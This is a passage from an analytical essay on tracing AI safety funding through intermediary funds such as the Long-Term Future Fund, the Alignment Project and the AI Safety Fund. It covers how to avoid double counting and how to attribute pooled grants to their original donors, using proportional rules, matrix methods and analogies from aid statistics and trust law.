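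Public lists of AI safety grants have no such identifier, and small donors publish nothing. According to McAleese, about half of the LTFF's funding in 2022 came from direct donations and about 40% from Open Philanthropy. A total that included Open Philanthropy's gift for that year but left out the LTFF's list would therefore miss at least half of the fund's money.

*Financing Global Health 2023* (2024), from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME), lists a source (the original donor), a channel (the agency that pays the money out) and a recipient country for each payment of health aid. IHME uses agencies' records of income and spending to count transfers between agencies only once. For AI safety, one row might have Moskovitz and Tuna as the source, the LTFF as the channel and a researcher as the recipient. Because each amount has only one row, the total is the same whether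 you group the rows by source or by channel. A chain with two intermediaries needs two channel columns.

This is the best format of the three for a small dataset, but it needs more information, which arrives late. IHME's 2024 edition could divide health aid by source up to 2023 but by recipient country only up to 2022. IHME's *Methods Annex* to an earlier edition says that its estimates for the most recent years may include some double-counting, because data on transfers between channels were missing. A total for AI safety has the same weakness, since a compiler is most likely to miss a transfer in the latest year, which is the year readers care about most.

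### What spoils the matching, and in which direction

The table shows the direction of each error relative to the amount that AI safety projects received in the year. Subtracting a gift from an intermediary's grants produces the same total as deleting the gift, so the first column of results covers both methods. The last column covers deleting the intermediary's grants altogether, as G-FINDER's default view does.

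| Complication | Delete the gift to the intermediary | Delete the intermediary's grants |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-year gift entered in full at the start | No error | Too high at first, then too low |
| Gift spent in a later year | No error | Too high at first, then too low |
| Intermediary's costs and fees | No error | Too high |
| Intermediary also funds other causes | No error if its grants are sorted by cause | Too high if the whole gift counts as AI safety |
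| Gift and grants in different currencies | No error | Either direction |
| Gift paid for the intermediary's own work | Too low | No error |
| Intermediary's grant list is incomplete | Too low | No error |
| Some of the intermediary's donors publish nothing | No error | Too low |
| Project returned the grant | Too high | Too high if the gift stays in |

Deleting the gift to the intermediary is usually safer for a total, provided that the intermediary publishes a complete list of its grants. As of mid-2026, the LTFF had posted no grant updates since the first quarter of 2024, so a compiler who deleted gifts to the LTFF for later years would have had few published grants to count instead.

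Multi-year grants made directly to projects distort annual totals under either method. Open Philanthropy's $11 million grant in 2021 to the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group at Berkeley, covered five years, or $2.2 million a year if spread evenly. Counting it all in 2021 overstates that year by $8.8 million and understates each of the next four by $2.2 million, though the errors cancel over the full five years. McAleese found that annual funding in his chart grew by about $13 million a year on average, so the 2021 overstatement can look like two thirds of a normal year's growth.

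US foundations report grants paid and grants approved for future payment in separate tables of the same tax return. The tables overlap from one year to the next, as OpenGrants points out, so adding them makes the total too high. Policy Cures Research's *Introduction to the G-FINDER project* avoids this problem by counting only money the recipient already has. Candid mostly has figures for amounts paid, but where it has only the authorised amount, it enters the whole grant in the year of authorisation.

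Pledges not yet turned into grants carry an even greater risk of double counting. Clerkin recommends analysing them separately, because nobody can reliably tell which later grants fulfil them. The OpenAI Foundation's $130 million for AI resilience was still being finalised when Zaremba wrote about it. Anyone who recorded the full amount then and adds the individual grants as they appear will count the same money twice.

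Intermediaries' costs are easier to handle, as long as the total always measures money at the same point in the chain. Manifund charges 5%, so donors give $4.2 million to fund a $4 million regranting budget, and a total based on their gifts is $200,000 higher than the amount projects receive. IHME subtracts development agencies' administrative costs when it adds health aid to countries' own health spending.

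Double counting is harder to remove when a fund supports several causes, because the gift to the fund may be labeled differently from the fund's grants. If Open Philanthropy had classed its whole $3.1 million gift to the LTFF as AI safety, a total that kept the gift and deleted the LTFF's grants would have included about $1 million for other causes. If the gift is instead labeled something like "community building", it won't be on a list of AI safety grants, so subtracting it would make the total too low.

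Exchange rates matter only when a compiler subtracts a gift from the recipient's grants or substitutes one for the other. OpenAI gave £5.6 million to the UK's Alignment Project, which is $7 million at $1.25 to the pound and $7.56 million at $1.35. Using one rate for the gift and the other for the project's grants would make the total $560,000 too high or too low. It is best to match the amounts in the original currency and convert once. Financial years need a similar convention, and Policy Cures Research assigns each one to the calendar year in which most of it falls.

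Returned grants inflate the total if they stay on the list. The FTX Future Fund, a large grantmaker in 2022, collapsed when the cryptocurrency exchange behind it went bankrupt that November, and many grants made after 11 August had to be returned. McAleese therefore left out the fund's grants after 1 August, which gave him about $32 million for AI safety. He warned that even this could be too high if the fund never paid some of the earlier grants. If another donor replaced a returned grant, a list that kept both would show two grants for work that received one.

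### Two published totals, tested

A forum post added up effective altruism's funding for 2023 and reached a total of $778 million. It counted $691 million for Open Philanthropy (89% of the total), $33 million for SFF, $14 million for EA Funds and about $40 million for four other entries.

This counts some Open Philanthropy money twice, because the $14 million for EA Funds covers the LTFF, which had $3.1 million from Open Philanthropy. Removing the duplicate raises Open Philanthropy's share from 88.8% to 89.2%. If every dollar that EA Funds granted had come from Open Philanthropy, the share would be 90.5%. Correcting the error makes little difference, and it strengthens the post's conclusion that one funder dominates.

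Whether to count GiveWell's $318 million matters much more. The post's author suspected a double count, since Open Philanthropy gives to GiveWell, but left the money out mainly because much of it came from people outside the movement. That may be reasonable, but it gives the same share for Open Philanthropy, 89%, as assuming that all of GiveWell's money came from Open Philanthropy, which it did not. Counting the $318 million as if none of it came from Open Philanthropy would lower the share to 63%. The correct share for a total that includes GiveWell is between these two figures, depending on how much of GiveWell's money was Open Philanthropy's.

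The second example is a roundup of AI safety funders from mid-2026. Its compiler warns that some money may appear in more than one row, such as Coefficient Giving's grants to BlueDot and grants that the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund makes through Manifund, but says this shouldn't substantially change the overall picture. The exact overlaps are not public, but one can set an upper limit on each.

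| Possible overlap | Most it could be |
|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving's money in BlueDot's grants | $4 million, if BlueDot meets its target |
| Tactical Opportunities Fund's money in Manifund's grants | $6 million, at Manifund's pace in early 2026 |
| LTFF's contribution to Lightcone Commons | $2 million |
| Moskovitz's contribution to Lightcone Commons, if Coefficient's row includes it | $5 million |
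| Tallinn's contribution to Lightcone Commons, if SFF's row includes it | $10 million |
| Total | $27 million |

Coefficient gave $157 million to technical AI safety research in 2025, and Longview's running total for AI rose by $177 million in the first half of 2026. The $27 million is 8% of those two amounts combined. That share falls below 6% if Coefficient doubles its giving in 2026, as the roundup expects, and including the other large funders would lower it further. The compiler's claim therefore holds for the field's total, at least for these overlaps.

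An overlap between Coefficient and Longview could be more serious. Both advise wealthy donors, and if a donor took advice from both on the same grant, each might count it. If that happened with a tenth of Longview's $177 million, about $18 million would be counted twice, more than any duplicate in the table. There is no particular reason to think the overlap is that large, but outsiders can't check because neither organisation publishes all its grants.

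The claim fails for the smaller funders. Lightcone Commons, Manifund, BlueDot, the LTFF and the Tactical Opportunities Fund together total roughly $50 million a year, counting only one round of Lightcone Commons. Every overlap in the table involves at least one of them. If every overlap were as large as possible, only about $23 million of that total would appear nowhere else in the roundup. The smaller figure is the relevant one for a researcher who has been turned down by Coefficient and SFF and hopes these five have separate money.

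## Dividing a pooled fund's grants among its donors

Netting the lists gives a reliable total, but it leaves a pooled fund's grants under the fund's own name or, at best, split between one known donor and "other donors". Tracing a project's money to its original donors requires dividing each of the fund's grants among everyone who paid into the fund. A pool doesn't tie grants to particular donors, so the division needs a rule. The usual rule is to split every grant in proportion to what each donor contributed.

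### The proportional rule

Suppose several donors give a fund the amounts *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on, which add up to *X*, and the fund makes a grant of *g*. Every dollar in the account was equally available for the grant, so each of the *X* dollars gets the same credit, *g* / *X*. Donor *i* supplied *x_i* of those dollars, so the donor's part of the grant is

*x_i* × *g* / *X* = *w_i* × *g*

where *w_i* = *x_i* / *X* is the donor's share of the fund. A donor who gave $3 million of a fund's $10 million has a share of 0.3, and a $50,000 grant from the fund counts as $15,000 from that donor and $35,000 from the others.

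The shares add up to 1, so the parts add up to the grant. The rule also gives a couple the same combined amount whether the records list them as one donor or two. Splitting each grant equally among the donors would give the couple more if they were listed as two.

Each donor is credited with a share of every grant, including grants the donor would have refused to make. Someone who supplied 30% of the fund to support its technical research is still credited with 30% of its policy grants. This is reasonable for tracing money, since the donor let the fund choose the projects, but it makes the results poor evidence of what a donor wanted to support.

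If the fund's grants total *G*, the amount attributed to the donor is *w_i* × *G*. This equals the donor's gift only if the fund has granted everything it received. Otherwise, the fund still holds some of the gift or has spent it on costs.

### The OECD's imputed multilateral aid

Statisticians who track foreign aid have the same problem. Governments give money to agencies such as the UN's World Food Programme (WFP), which pool it and spend it in many countries. A full account of what one government gave Sudan should include its part of what the agencies spent there. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which compiles the aid statistics of donor governments, calls this part imputed multilateral aid. OECD (2024) gives the calculation in three steps:

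1. Find the percentage of an agency's spending from core resources (money the agency can spend as it chooses) that went to each country.
2. Multiply that percentage by the donor's contribution to the agency's core resources in the same year.
3. Add up the results for all agencies.

In the OECD's example, WFP spends 10% of its core resources in Sudan and donor A contributes $50 million, so A's imputed aid to Sudan through WFP is $5 million.

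This method resembles the proportional rule, but it multiplies the donor's gift by the recipient's share of spending, while the proportional rule multiplies the recipient's grant by the donor's share of income. The two agree when the agency spends exactly what it receives. Suppose WFP received $500 million in core money that year and spent $400 million, of which $40 million went to Sudan. Donor A supplied 10% of the income, so the proportional rule gives A $4 million of the spending in Sudan instead of the OECD's $5 million. In general, the OECD's figure is *X* / *G* times the proportional rule's.

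The OECD chose its version because its statistics are meant to measure donors' effort. Summed over all countries, its method assigns all of A's $50 million, even though WFP has spent only $400 million of its $500 million. The proportional rule assigns $40 million and leaves the other $10 million for a later year. The OECD points out that a different approach is needed to show how much of a recipient's money came from a particular donor, and it uses one for its climate finance figures, where it calculates the share of each institution's spending attributable to developed countries. The UK government's *UK Imputed multilateral share estimates quality report* also describes something close to the proportional rule, taking Britain's pro-rata share of each agency's reported spending.

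For AI safety, the proportional rule suits a total of what projects received, and the OECD's formula suits a list of what each donor gave, so the figures in a dataset that uses both will not add up.

The OECD also leaves some money unassigned. It imputes the spending of about 20 agencies, which receive around 90% of what donors give to multilateral bodies, and leaves out the other agencies because it has no data on their spending. A compiler of AI safety grants can likewise leave a fund's grants in the fund's name when its income is unknown.

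### When one fund pays into another

Suppose fund X gets 60% of its money from donor A and 40% from small donors. Fund Y gets half its money from X and half from donor C. X's gift to Y has the same mix as the rest of X's money, so Y's money is 30% from A (half of 60%), 20% from small donors (half of 40%) and 50% from C. If Y gives a researcher $10,000, then $3,000 of it came from A.

With only a few funds, one can do this by hand, starting with the funds that have only original donors and working down the chain. With many funds, it is easier to use two matrices, each with one row per fund. *D* holds the share of each fund's money that came directly from each original donor, and *B* holds the share that came from each other fund. Each fund's rows in *D* and *B* together add up to 1.

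Let *U* be the matrix of ultimate shares, which is what we want to know. A fund's ultimate shares are its direct shares plus its part of the ultimate shares of the funds that gave to it:

*U* = *D* + *BU*

Moving *BU* to the left gives (*I* − *B*)*U* = *D*, where *I* is the identity matrix, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Therefore

*U* = (*I* − *B*)⁻¹*D*

A spreadsheet can compute this for chains of any length. It can also do so when funds give to each other, where working down the chain by hand fails because there is no fund to start with.

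### Funds that give to each other

Now let X get 10% of its money from Y, 50% from A and 40% from small donors, while Y still gets half its money from X and half from C. The first three columns of figures are *D* and the last two are *B*.

| | A | Small donors | C | Fund X | Fund Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fund X | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Fund Y | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

Of each dollar in X, 50 cents came straight from A and 40 cents from small donors. The other 10 cents came from Y, which got 5 cents of it from C and 5 cents from X. Those last 5 cents have the same origins as any other money in X, so they are again half from A, and so on. Each trip round the loop deals with 5% of what the previous trip dealt with. The sum 1 + 0.05 + 0.05² + … comes to 1 / 0.95, so each donor's final share of X is the share found on the first trip divided by 0.95:

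| | A | Small donors | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fund X | 52.6% | 42.1% | 5.3% |
| Fund Y | 26.3% | 21.1% | 52.6% |

The formula gives the same table. C never gave X anything and still accounts for about 5% of X's money.

The shares can be checked against dollar amounts. Suppose X receives $100 ($50 from A, $40 from small donors and $10 from Y) and passes $40 to Y and $60 to projects. Y receives $80 ($40 from X and $40 from C) and passes $10 to X and $70 to projects. Projects receive $130, the same as the original donors gave. Applying the ultimate shares to the $60 and the $70 attributes $31.58 + $18.42 = $50 to A, which is the amount A gave.

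The shares should apply only to grants that reach projects. Applying them to everything the two funds paid out ($100 and $80) would credit A with $73.68, nearly 50% more than A gave. This repeats the double count from the earlier netting exercise. *The network of global corporate control* (2011), a study of who owns large companies, reports a similar error in a basic method of adding up indirect control, which severely overestimates the power of companies inside a loop and of shareholders upstream of one.

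According to *Backbone of complex networks of corporations* (2009), another study of company ownership, the inverse exists if the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of links is below 1. For funds, this condition holds as long as every fund gets some money from an original donor, directly or through other funds. It would fail for two funds whose only income was each other's gifts, but such funds would never have had money to give. If a spreadsheet returns an error when computing the inverse, a donor is probably missing.

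Loops are probably rare among AI safety funds, and a loop in annual data is partly an artefact of combining a year's gifts. If X gave to Y in March and Y gave to X in October, none of X's March gift can have come from Y's October one. Processing the gifts in order of their exact dates would remove the loop.

Economists have used this method on much larger networks. Casella (2019), in *Looking through conduit FDI in search of ultimate investors*, applied it to foreign direct investment, much of which passes through financial centres such as Luxembourg before reaching its final destination. He describes the calculation as a walk backwards. The walk starts with a dollar in the recipient country and moves to a direct investor chosen at random in proportion to the recorded shares. If that investor is the real source, the walk stops. If it is only a conduit, the walk moves to one of the conduit's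 own investors, chosen in the same way, and continues until it reaches a real source. A country's ultimate share is the probability that the walk stops there, which the matrix inverse gives without simulation.

Intermediaries can greatly distort shares. Luxembourg and the Netherlands together held 41% of the foreign investment in Germany by direct investor, but 14% by ultimate investor. The United States held 8% by direct investor and 21% by ultimate investor. Few countries publish both sets of figures, so Casella estimated the ultimate shares for over 100 countries. His estimates lowered Hong Kong's share of foreign investment in China from 48% to 12% and raised the United States' share from 3% to 12%. He checked his estimates against official figures, but calls the evidence from those checks preliminary.

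Each step of the backward walk depends only on which fund the dollar has reached, not on what the dollar was later spent on, so the method assumes that every grant from a fund has the same mix of donors. That is false for Manifund's regrantors, whose budgets can have different donors. Each budget therefore needs its own row in the matrices, as if it were a separate fund.

### Earmarks, balances and costs

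So far the share *w* has been a given. In practice one has to decide which gifts to count, and the decision can change the answer more than any error in the data. A small fund with three donors is enough to show this. In year 1 the fund receives $300,000 from A and later $100,000 from B, and grants $200,000. In year 2 it receives $400,000 from C and then grants $300,000, which leaves $300,000 in the bank. These are the possible answers to who paid for the $300,000 of grants in year 2:

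| Rule | A | B | C | C's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 2's gifts only | $0 | $0 | $300,000 | 100% |
| Running balance | $75,000 | $25,000 | $200,000 | 67% |
| All gifts to date | $112,500 | $37,500 | $150,000 | 50% |
| First in, first out | $100,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 | 33% |
| Running balance, $100,000 of C's gift earmarked | $60,000 | $20,000 | $220,000 | 73% |
| Running balance, A pays $100,000 of costs | $30,000 | $30,000 | $240,000 | 80% |

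The easiest rule is to divide each year's grants among that year's donors, because it requires only one year's accounts. It misattributes grants whenever a fund carries money over, and it fails when a fund stops raising money and spends what it has left. If this fund receives nothing in year 3 and grants its last $300,000, the rule has no donors to credit.

The running balance records whose money is still in the account. At the end of year 1, the $200,000 left over is $150,000 from A and $50,000 from B. C's gift brings the total to $600,000, so year 2's grants are attributed 25% to A, about 8% to B and 67% to C. Once the account is empty, the amounts attributed to each donor add up to exactly what that donor gave.

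Using all gifts to date ignores that half of A's and B's money was already spent on year 1's grants. Applying the rule every year until the fund is empty credits A with $375,000 for giving $300,000, and C with $300,000 for giving $400,000. The rule is harmless if applied once, to the whole life of the fund, but then it can't produce annual figures.

First in, first out treats each grant as spending the oldest gift that still has money left. Under this rule, A's money funded all of year 1's grants, and year 2's grants used A's last $100,000, then B's $100,000, then $100,000 of C's. The totals are correct in the end, but if B had given before A, year 1's grants would have used all of B's money and B would have funded none of year 2's. Lowrie and Todd, in *In Defence of the North American Rolling Charge*, compare the rule to a bus queue and object that the chance order of payments can matter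 a great deal.

Courts have had to choose between these rules when someone mixes several people's money in one account and then loses some of it. In *Tracing, Mixing, and Innocent Claimants*, English and Hafeez-Baig give the example of a trustee who takes £1,000 each from A and B, spends £1,000, takes £1,000 from C and spends another £200. That leaves £1,800. First in, first out gives A nothing, B £800 and C £1,000. Equal treatment of all contributions gives them £600 each. The running balance, which lawyers call the rolling charge, gives A and B £450 each and C £900.

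First in, first out comes from an 1816 English case about which debts a payment to or from a bank settled. It is probably still the default in English law, but judges readily set it aside. Australian courts have rejected it for mixed funds, and in 2020 the New South Wales Court of Appeal adopted a simplified rolling charge, which English and Hafeez-Baig want English courts to adopt too. English courts have usually divided the remaining money in proportion to the original contributions, because the rolling charge is expensive to work out when there are many claimants and payments. Law Journals' *The Charity Commission for England and Wales v Framjee & ors* reports that the same three rules came up for a charity that had pooled donations meant for causes its donors had named and no longer had enough to pay them all.

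The lawyers' objection to the running balance is weaker for an AI safety fund, which may have a few dozen donors worth tracking. Using annual totals instead of individual payments also reduces the calculation to a few spreadsheet lines per year. The running balance is the best rule where the fund publishes its income by donor and its grants by year. Where those figures are incomplete, pooling two or three years is better than relying on one. The OECD similarly averages over the current year and the one before when it estimates how much of an agency's spending goes to climate projects.

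Funds carry over money often enough for this to matter. *JueYan Zhang*, an undated profile on the Schmidt Sciences website, reports that the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which Zhang runs, had raised more than $10 million and disbursed more than $7 million since September 2023. If both figures are roughly accurate, nearly a third of the money was unspent, and one year's donors were paying for some of the next year's grants.

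Earmarked money should come out before any division. Suppose C had given $100,000 of the $400,000 for one particular project. That project's $100,000 is then all C's. The other $200,000 of grants comes from a pool of $500,000, of which C supplied 60%. C's share of the year's grants rises only from 67% to 73%, but the effect on individual projects is much larger, because one of them is now entirely C's and the others are only 60% C's. (If the fund would have supported the project anyway, the earmark changed nothing except the bookkeeping. That is a question about what the gift caused, which no division of the money can answer.)

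Operating costs change donors' shares of the grants only when a donor pays for them separately. If the fund takes its costs out of the common pool, every donor bears them in proportion to their contribution. But if A agreed to cover $100,000 of staff costs in year 2, that money didn't go to projects. A has only $50,000 left in the pool, and A's part of the grants falls from $75,000 to $30,000. A compiler who missed this would credit A with 2.5 times as much project support as A gave that year.

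### The Alignment Project's sixteen backers

The Alignment Project is a good test of the proportional rule because it is large and several of its backers also fund AI safety in other ways. The UK government announced it in July 2025 with over £15 million. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* announced another £12 million from existing and new partners and named the first 60 grants. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, or 21% of the £27 million total. Under the proportional rule, it paid about £93,000 of an average grant of £450,000.

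The fund had made no grants before OpenAI joined, so the running balance gives the same 21% as the simple proportional rule. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, however, describes the gift as increasing the number of already vetted projects that the fund could support, which suggests that OpenAI paid only for the last projects on the list. But nobody has published the ranking of projects, and each of the other late joiners could make the same claim.

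The rest is harder. UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project*, the scheme's own web page, lists 16 backers with no amounts. Other sources supply a few:

| Backer | Published amount | Share of £27 million |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | £5.6 million | 21% |
| Canadian government | Up to C$1 million (about £0.55 million), for Canadian research | Up to 2% |
| Amazon Web Services | Up to £5 million in cloud credits | Not clear whether the total includes it |
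| All the others | None | Unknown |

So, excluding the cloud credits, more than three quarters of the money has no published breakdown by donor. The British government probably supplied the largest part, since its institute leads the project, but no published figure confirms this. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* gives OpenAI's amount but mentions only "additional support from Microsoft and others".

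The 16 names also represent fewer than 16 original donors. The UK AI Security Institute, UK Research and Innovation and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency all spend the British government's money, so they should share one line. Canada appears twice, as the Canadian AI Safety Institute and the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR). The federal government's money goes from the institute to CIFAR and then to the Alignment Project, according to BetaKit's *Canada’s AI safety institute pledges $1 million to UK counterpart*. Renaissance Philanthropy is on the list too, and OpenAI credits it with helping to administer OpenAI's grant. It may also have given its own money, but a compiler who entered it as a donor only because it is listed might be counting OpenAI twice.

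CIFAR describes the Canadian contribution as specifically for Canadian research, so it should go to Canadian projects before anyone divides the rest. This raises OpenAI's share only slightly, from 20.7% of the whole fund to 21.2% of the remainder. But the attribution of a single Canadian project with a £500,000 grant could change from a mixture of donors that is 2% Canadian to the Canadian government alone.

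Contributions in kind are a bigger problem for the proportional rule, which assumes that any pound in the fund could have gone to any project. Amazon's computing credits, for example, cannot pay a mathematician's salary. The institute puts together a separate package for each project, which may include cash, computing credits and help from expert researchers. According to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic supply the computing, and private investors offer venture capital to companies.

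The solution is to treat cash and computing as two funds, each with its own shares. Suppose £5 million of the £27 million was Amazon's computing credits. OpenAI's share of the remaining £22 million in cash is then 25%, and a project that received only cash would be attributed 25% to OpenAI and none to Amazon. If the credits were instead additional to the £27 million, OpenAI supplied 21% of the cash and 17.5% of the total support. An annual total for the field might reasonably include computing credits, but its compilers should disclose this, since a credit's list price may be well above what it cost the company.

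The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund is the backer that requires the matrix method, but almost none of the data the method needs is available. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) notes that the Alignment Project publishes no amounts for its individual funders. OpenAI's figure is public, but the Tactical Opportunities Fund's is not, so the fund's entry in *B* is unknown. Its row in *D* is also unknown because its own description on Manifund names no donors. Manifold (2025), in a draft marked as very out of date, describes the donors as people who give between $100,000 and $10 million a year.

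If the fund had given £1 million, it would have supplied 3.7% of the £27 million, and a person who supplied a fifth of the fund's money would have paid for 0.7% of every Alignment Project grant. Without the donors' names, the best entry is "undisclosed donors of the Tactical Opportunities Fund". Each fund with secret donors should have its own column like this in *D*. The rows still add up to 1, the formula still works, and the unidentified money stays visible after it passes through another fund. Because these columns don't identify anyone, any conclusion about how concentrated the funding is has to allow for a range.

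### The AI Safety Fund's eight backers

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, set up the AI Safety Fund in October 2023. Its *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund* lists the fund's backers as the four companies, the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation, Eric Schmidt and Jaan Tallinn. It gives only a combined figure for the eight, over $10 million.

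None of the eight backers' shares has been published since, and there is no combined figure for the four companies, so the fund's records cannot show how much of its money came from the AI industry. Many readers would want to know this first, because some of the grants pay for evaluations of the kind of models the companies sell. An equal split would give each backer 12.5% and the industry half, but no evidence supports it, and a database that records it as eight amounts of $1.25 million will make a guess look like data.

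The proportional rule treats every grant as coming from all eight backers in the same proportions, but those proportions are unknown. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists 11 recipients of more than $5 million in total, including Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI systems. Apollo's grant should go in the dataset on a single line, "AI Safety Fund backers, shares undisclosed". It should not go under Tallinn, even in a list of everything he has funded, because his other giving is easy to trace through the "Source" column of SFF's tables, and adding a guess would make that data less reliable.

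The Schmidts could still be counted as two donors, because the 2023 announcement lists Eric Schmidt personally, while Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund*, the fund's current page, lists Schmidt Sciences. The Meridian Institute managed the fund until it announced in June 2025 that it was winding down, and the Forum took over. If a tax return shows Meridian paying the remaining balance to the Forum, the payment will look like a new AI safety gift from an unfamiliar donor. That money comes from the same $10 million, so it belongs in *B*, not *D*.

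## Tracing the Long-Term Future Fund's money from donors to projects

The Long-Term Future Fund's (LTFF) money is easier to trace than the AI Safety Fund's because the LTFF's managers and its largest institutional donor both published amounts. The LTFF began in 2017 and announced its closure in August 2026, after making more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million, or about $43,000 each. The main question is how much of that money came from Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. The two sets of published figures don't fully match, but they narrow the range of possible answers.

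### What the fund paid out

No single source gives the total for every year, so the table combines several.

| Grants made in | Amount | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $1.4 million | The fund's own report |
| 2021 | $4.7 million | Three payout reports, added up |
| 2022 | About $10 million | A rough figure from EA Funds staff |
| 2023 | $6.7 million | McAleese's count |
| 2024 | $5.4 million | McAleese's count |
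| 2017–2019 and 2025–2026 | About $6.8 million | What remains of the total |
| All years | Just under $35 million | EA Funds' count |

The 2021 figure is the sum of $1,650,795 from EA Funds' *May 2021* (2021) and two amounts reported by Bergal, Habryka and colleagues, $982,469 in *July 2021* and $2,081,577 in *Long-Term Future Fund*, which covers the second half of the year. A few grants in the earliest report may date from late 2020.

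The 2022 figure is the weakest. McAleese put the fund's spending since 2017 at about $20 million. If that total runs to the end of 2023, it leaves at most $7.2 million for 2022, and the last row would rise to about $9.6 million. *EA Funds organisational update* (2023) reports that EA Funds moved more than $35 million in 2022, but that total covers all four of its funds, not only this one.

The payout reports include some money that didn't come from the LTFF's donors. In late 2021 the managers referred two grants to private funders, $50,000 for the researcher John Wentworth and $60,000 for Peter Hartree's independent study. Both are in the report's list of grants, with a note about who paid. The LTFF was an adviser on these two grants, so anyone who copies the list without the notes will credit the LTFF's donors with $110,000 too much. Similarly, a forecasting tournament that had asked for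 $572,000 received $200,000 from the LTFF and the rest from another donor.

The LTFF's $200,000 grant to David Krueger's AI safety lab at Cambridge is harder to handle. The LTFF expected the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) to want to support him too, so the two funds agreed that the first $120,000 SFF decided to give Krueger would go to the LTFF instead. Suppose SFF then decided on $150,000. Krueger would get $200,000 from the LTFF and $30,000 from SFF, or $230,000 in all. If SFF listed the whole $150,000 under his name, the two funds' lists would add up to $350,000. Neither list would contain a grant from one fund to the other, so the usual search for such grants would miss the $120,000 counted twice.

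The LTFF expected up to $220,000 back from the grants in that report, including up to $100,000 from an app to fight pandemics. Its net spending in the period may therefore have been as low as $1.43 million.

### Tallinn's two gifts

Jaan Tallinn's gifts are the easiest to trace. The LTFF applied to SFF in early 2021 for $1 million to $1.5 million. By the July report, it had received $675,000, which Bergal and colleagues describe as coming from Tallinn through SFF.

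A larger gift of $1,417,000 followed at the end of the year. The managers' report attributes it only to the second 2021 funding round of the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which had three funders: Tallinn, Jed McCaleb and the Casey and Family Foundation. The "Source" column in the *SFF-2021-H2 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* lists Tallinn as the source of the LTFF's grant, and the amount in that row exactly matches what the LTFF reported receiving.

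The two gifts total $2,092,000. If the fund spent the $675,000 in 2021 and the $1,417,000 in 2022, Tallinn paid for about 14% of its grants in each year.

McAleese mentions SFF donations without giving amounts or dates, and these may be the same two gifts. If there were others, Tallinn's share is higher than this.

### Open Philanthropy's grants and the missing split

Open Philanthropy gave much more, but its grants went to EA Funds as a whole. Most of these grants also funded the EA Infrastructure Fund (EAIF), which supports the effective altruism movement, and several covered the cost of running EA Funds.

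| Date | Amount | Purpose | LTFF's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2022 | $7,783,000 over two years | LTFF and EAIF | Probably $2,583,000 |
| After February 2022 | $4,929,000 | EAIF | None |
| February 2023 | $3,150,000 | LTFF, EAIF and operating costs | Not stated |
| May 2023 | $3,370,000 | LTFF, EAIF and operating costs | Not stated |
| December 2023 | $5,026,513 | LTFF, EAIF and operating costs | Not stated |
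| After November 2022 | $602,000 | Operating costs | None |

The money was almost certainly Moskovitz and Tuna's. The couple's list of grants includes Good Ventures' *Effective Altruism Funds — Regranting Support* and *Effective Altruism Funds — Regranting and Operations Support (May 2023)*, and it is reasonable to assume they also funded the other two grants that the LTFF shared.

The LTFF's part of the February 2022 money is the only one that the records come close to giving. Open Philanthropy described the $7,783,000 as two grants for two funds, without giving either amount. But the LTFF's managers had already reported receiving $2,583,000 from Open Philanthropy at the end of 2021. Subtracting that from $7,783,000 leaves exactly $5,200,000 for the EAIF. Two unrelated amounts, each in whole thousands, would leave a multiple of $100,000 only about once in a hundred times, so the $2,583,000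 is very probably one of the two grants. (The dates differ by a month or two because the fund counted the money when it was awarded or promised, or because Good Ventures entered it late. Either way, the LTFF probably spent it in 2022 or after.)

The three 2023 grants total $11,546,513. Each paid for three things, so the LTFF's share could be anywhere from zero to the full amount and needs to be narrowed down.

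In the year before August 2023, Open Philanthropy covered EA Funds' whole operations budget, which EA Funds staff put at about $700,000 for all four funds. Subtracting this leaves about $10.8 million for regrants by the two funds.

The December grant is probably Open Philanthropy's payment under an offer to match other people's gifts. By 21 December, donors had given enough to claim the $3.5 million it had set aside for the LTFF, and the EAIF had claimed about $1.3 million. That totals $4.8 million, which leaves about $0.2 million of the grant for costs. The amounts fit well, but Open Philanthropy did not describe the grant as matching money.

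There is no equally specific information on how the February and May money was split. An equal split after costs would give each fund $2.9 million. The LTFF may have received more than half, since the EAIF already had the $4,929,000 that Open Philanthropy gave to it alone. But the EAIF got two thirds of the money in February 2022.

McAleese's figure for 2023 is $3.1 million. It could mean three things:

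- The LTFF received $3.1 million from Open Philanthropy in the whole year, and the $3.5 million of matching money arrived later or not in full.
- It received $3.1 million from the February and May grants, and the matching money came on top.
- The figure is really the February grant of $3.15 million, which the LTFF shared with the EAIF.

I think the middle reading fits the numbers best, since $3.1 million is close to half of the February and May money. It would also explain McAleese's statement that about half of the LTFF's funding came from Open Philanthropy, because $3.1 million is 46% of what the fund granted in 2023.

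The August 2023 *EA Funds organisational update* does not help rule out any of these possibilities. It said that most of the LTFF's money had come from sources other than Open Philanthropy, which is true under every assumption. Even if the LTFF had received every dollar of the February and May grants, Open Philanthropy would have given it only $9.1 million by then, less than half of the roughly $20 million that the fund had probably spent.

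Open Philanthropy also had some influence over the LTFF's choices. Asya Bergal chaired the fund from February 2021 and joined Open Philanthropy's staff that April, before any recorded Open Philanthropy money reached the fund. She planned to step down as chair in October 2023, when the two organisations were trying to separate. This influence doesn't change who the original donors were, though it would matter in a study of who chose the grants.

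### Individual donors and the Risks and Resilience Fund

Individual gifts are the largest part of the LTFF's income and the hardest to trace. EA Funds' *Institutional Funding* now lists Open Philanthropy as the largest institutional donor but does not list donors' shares of the funding.

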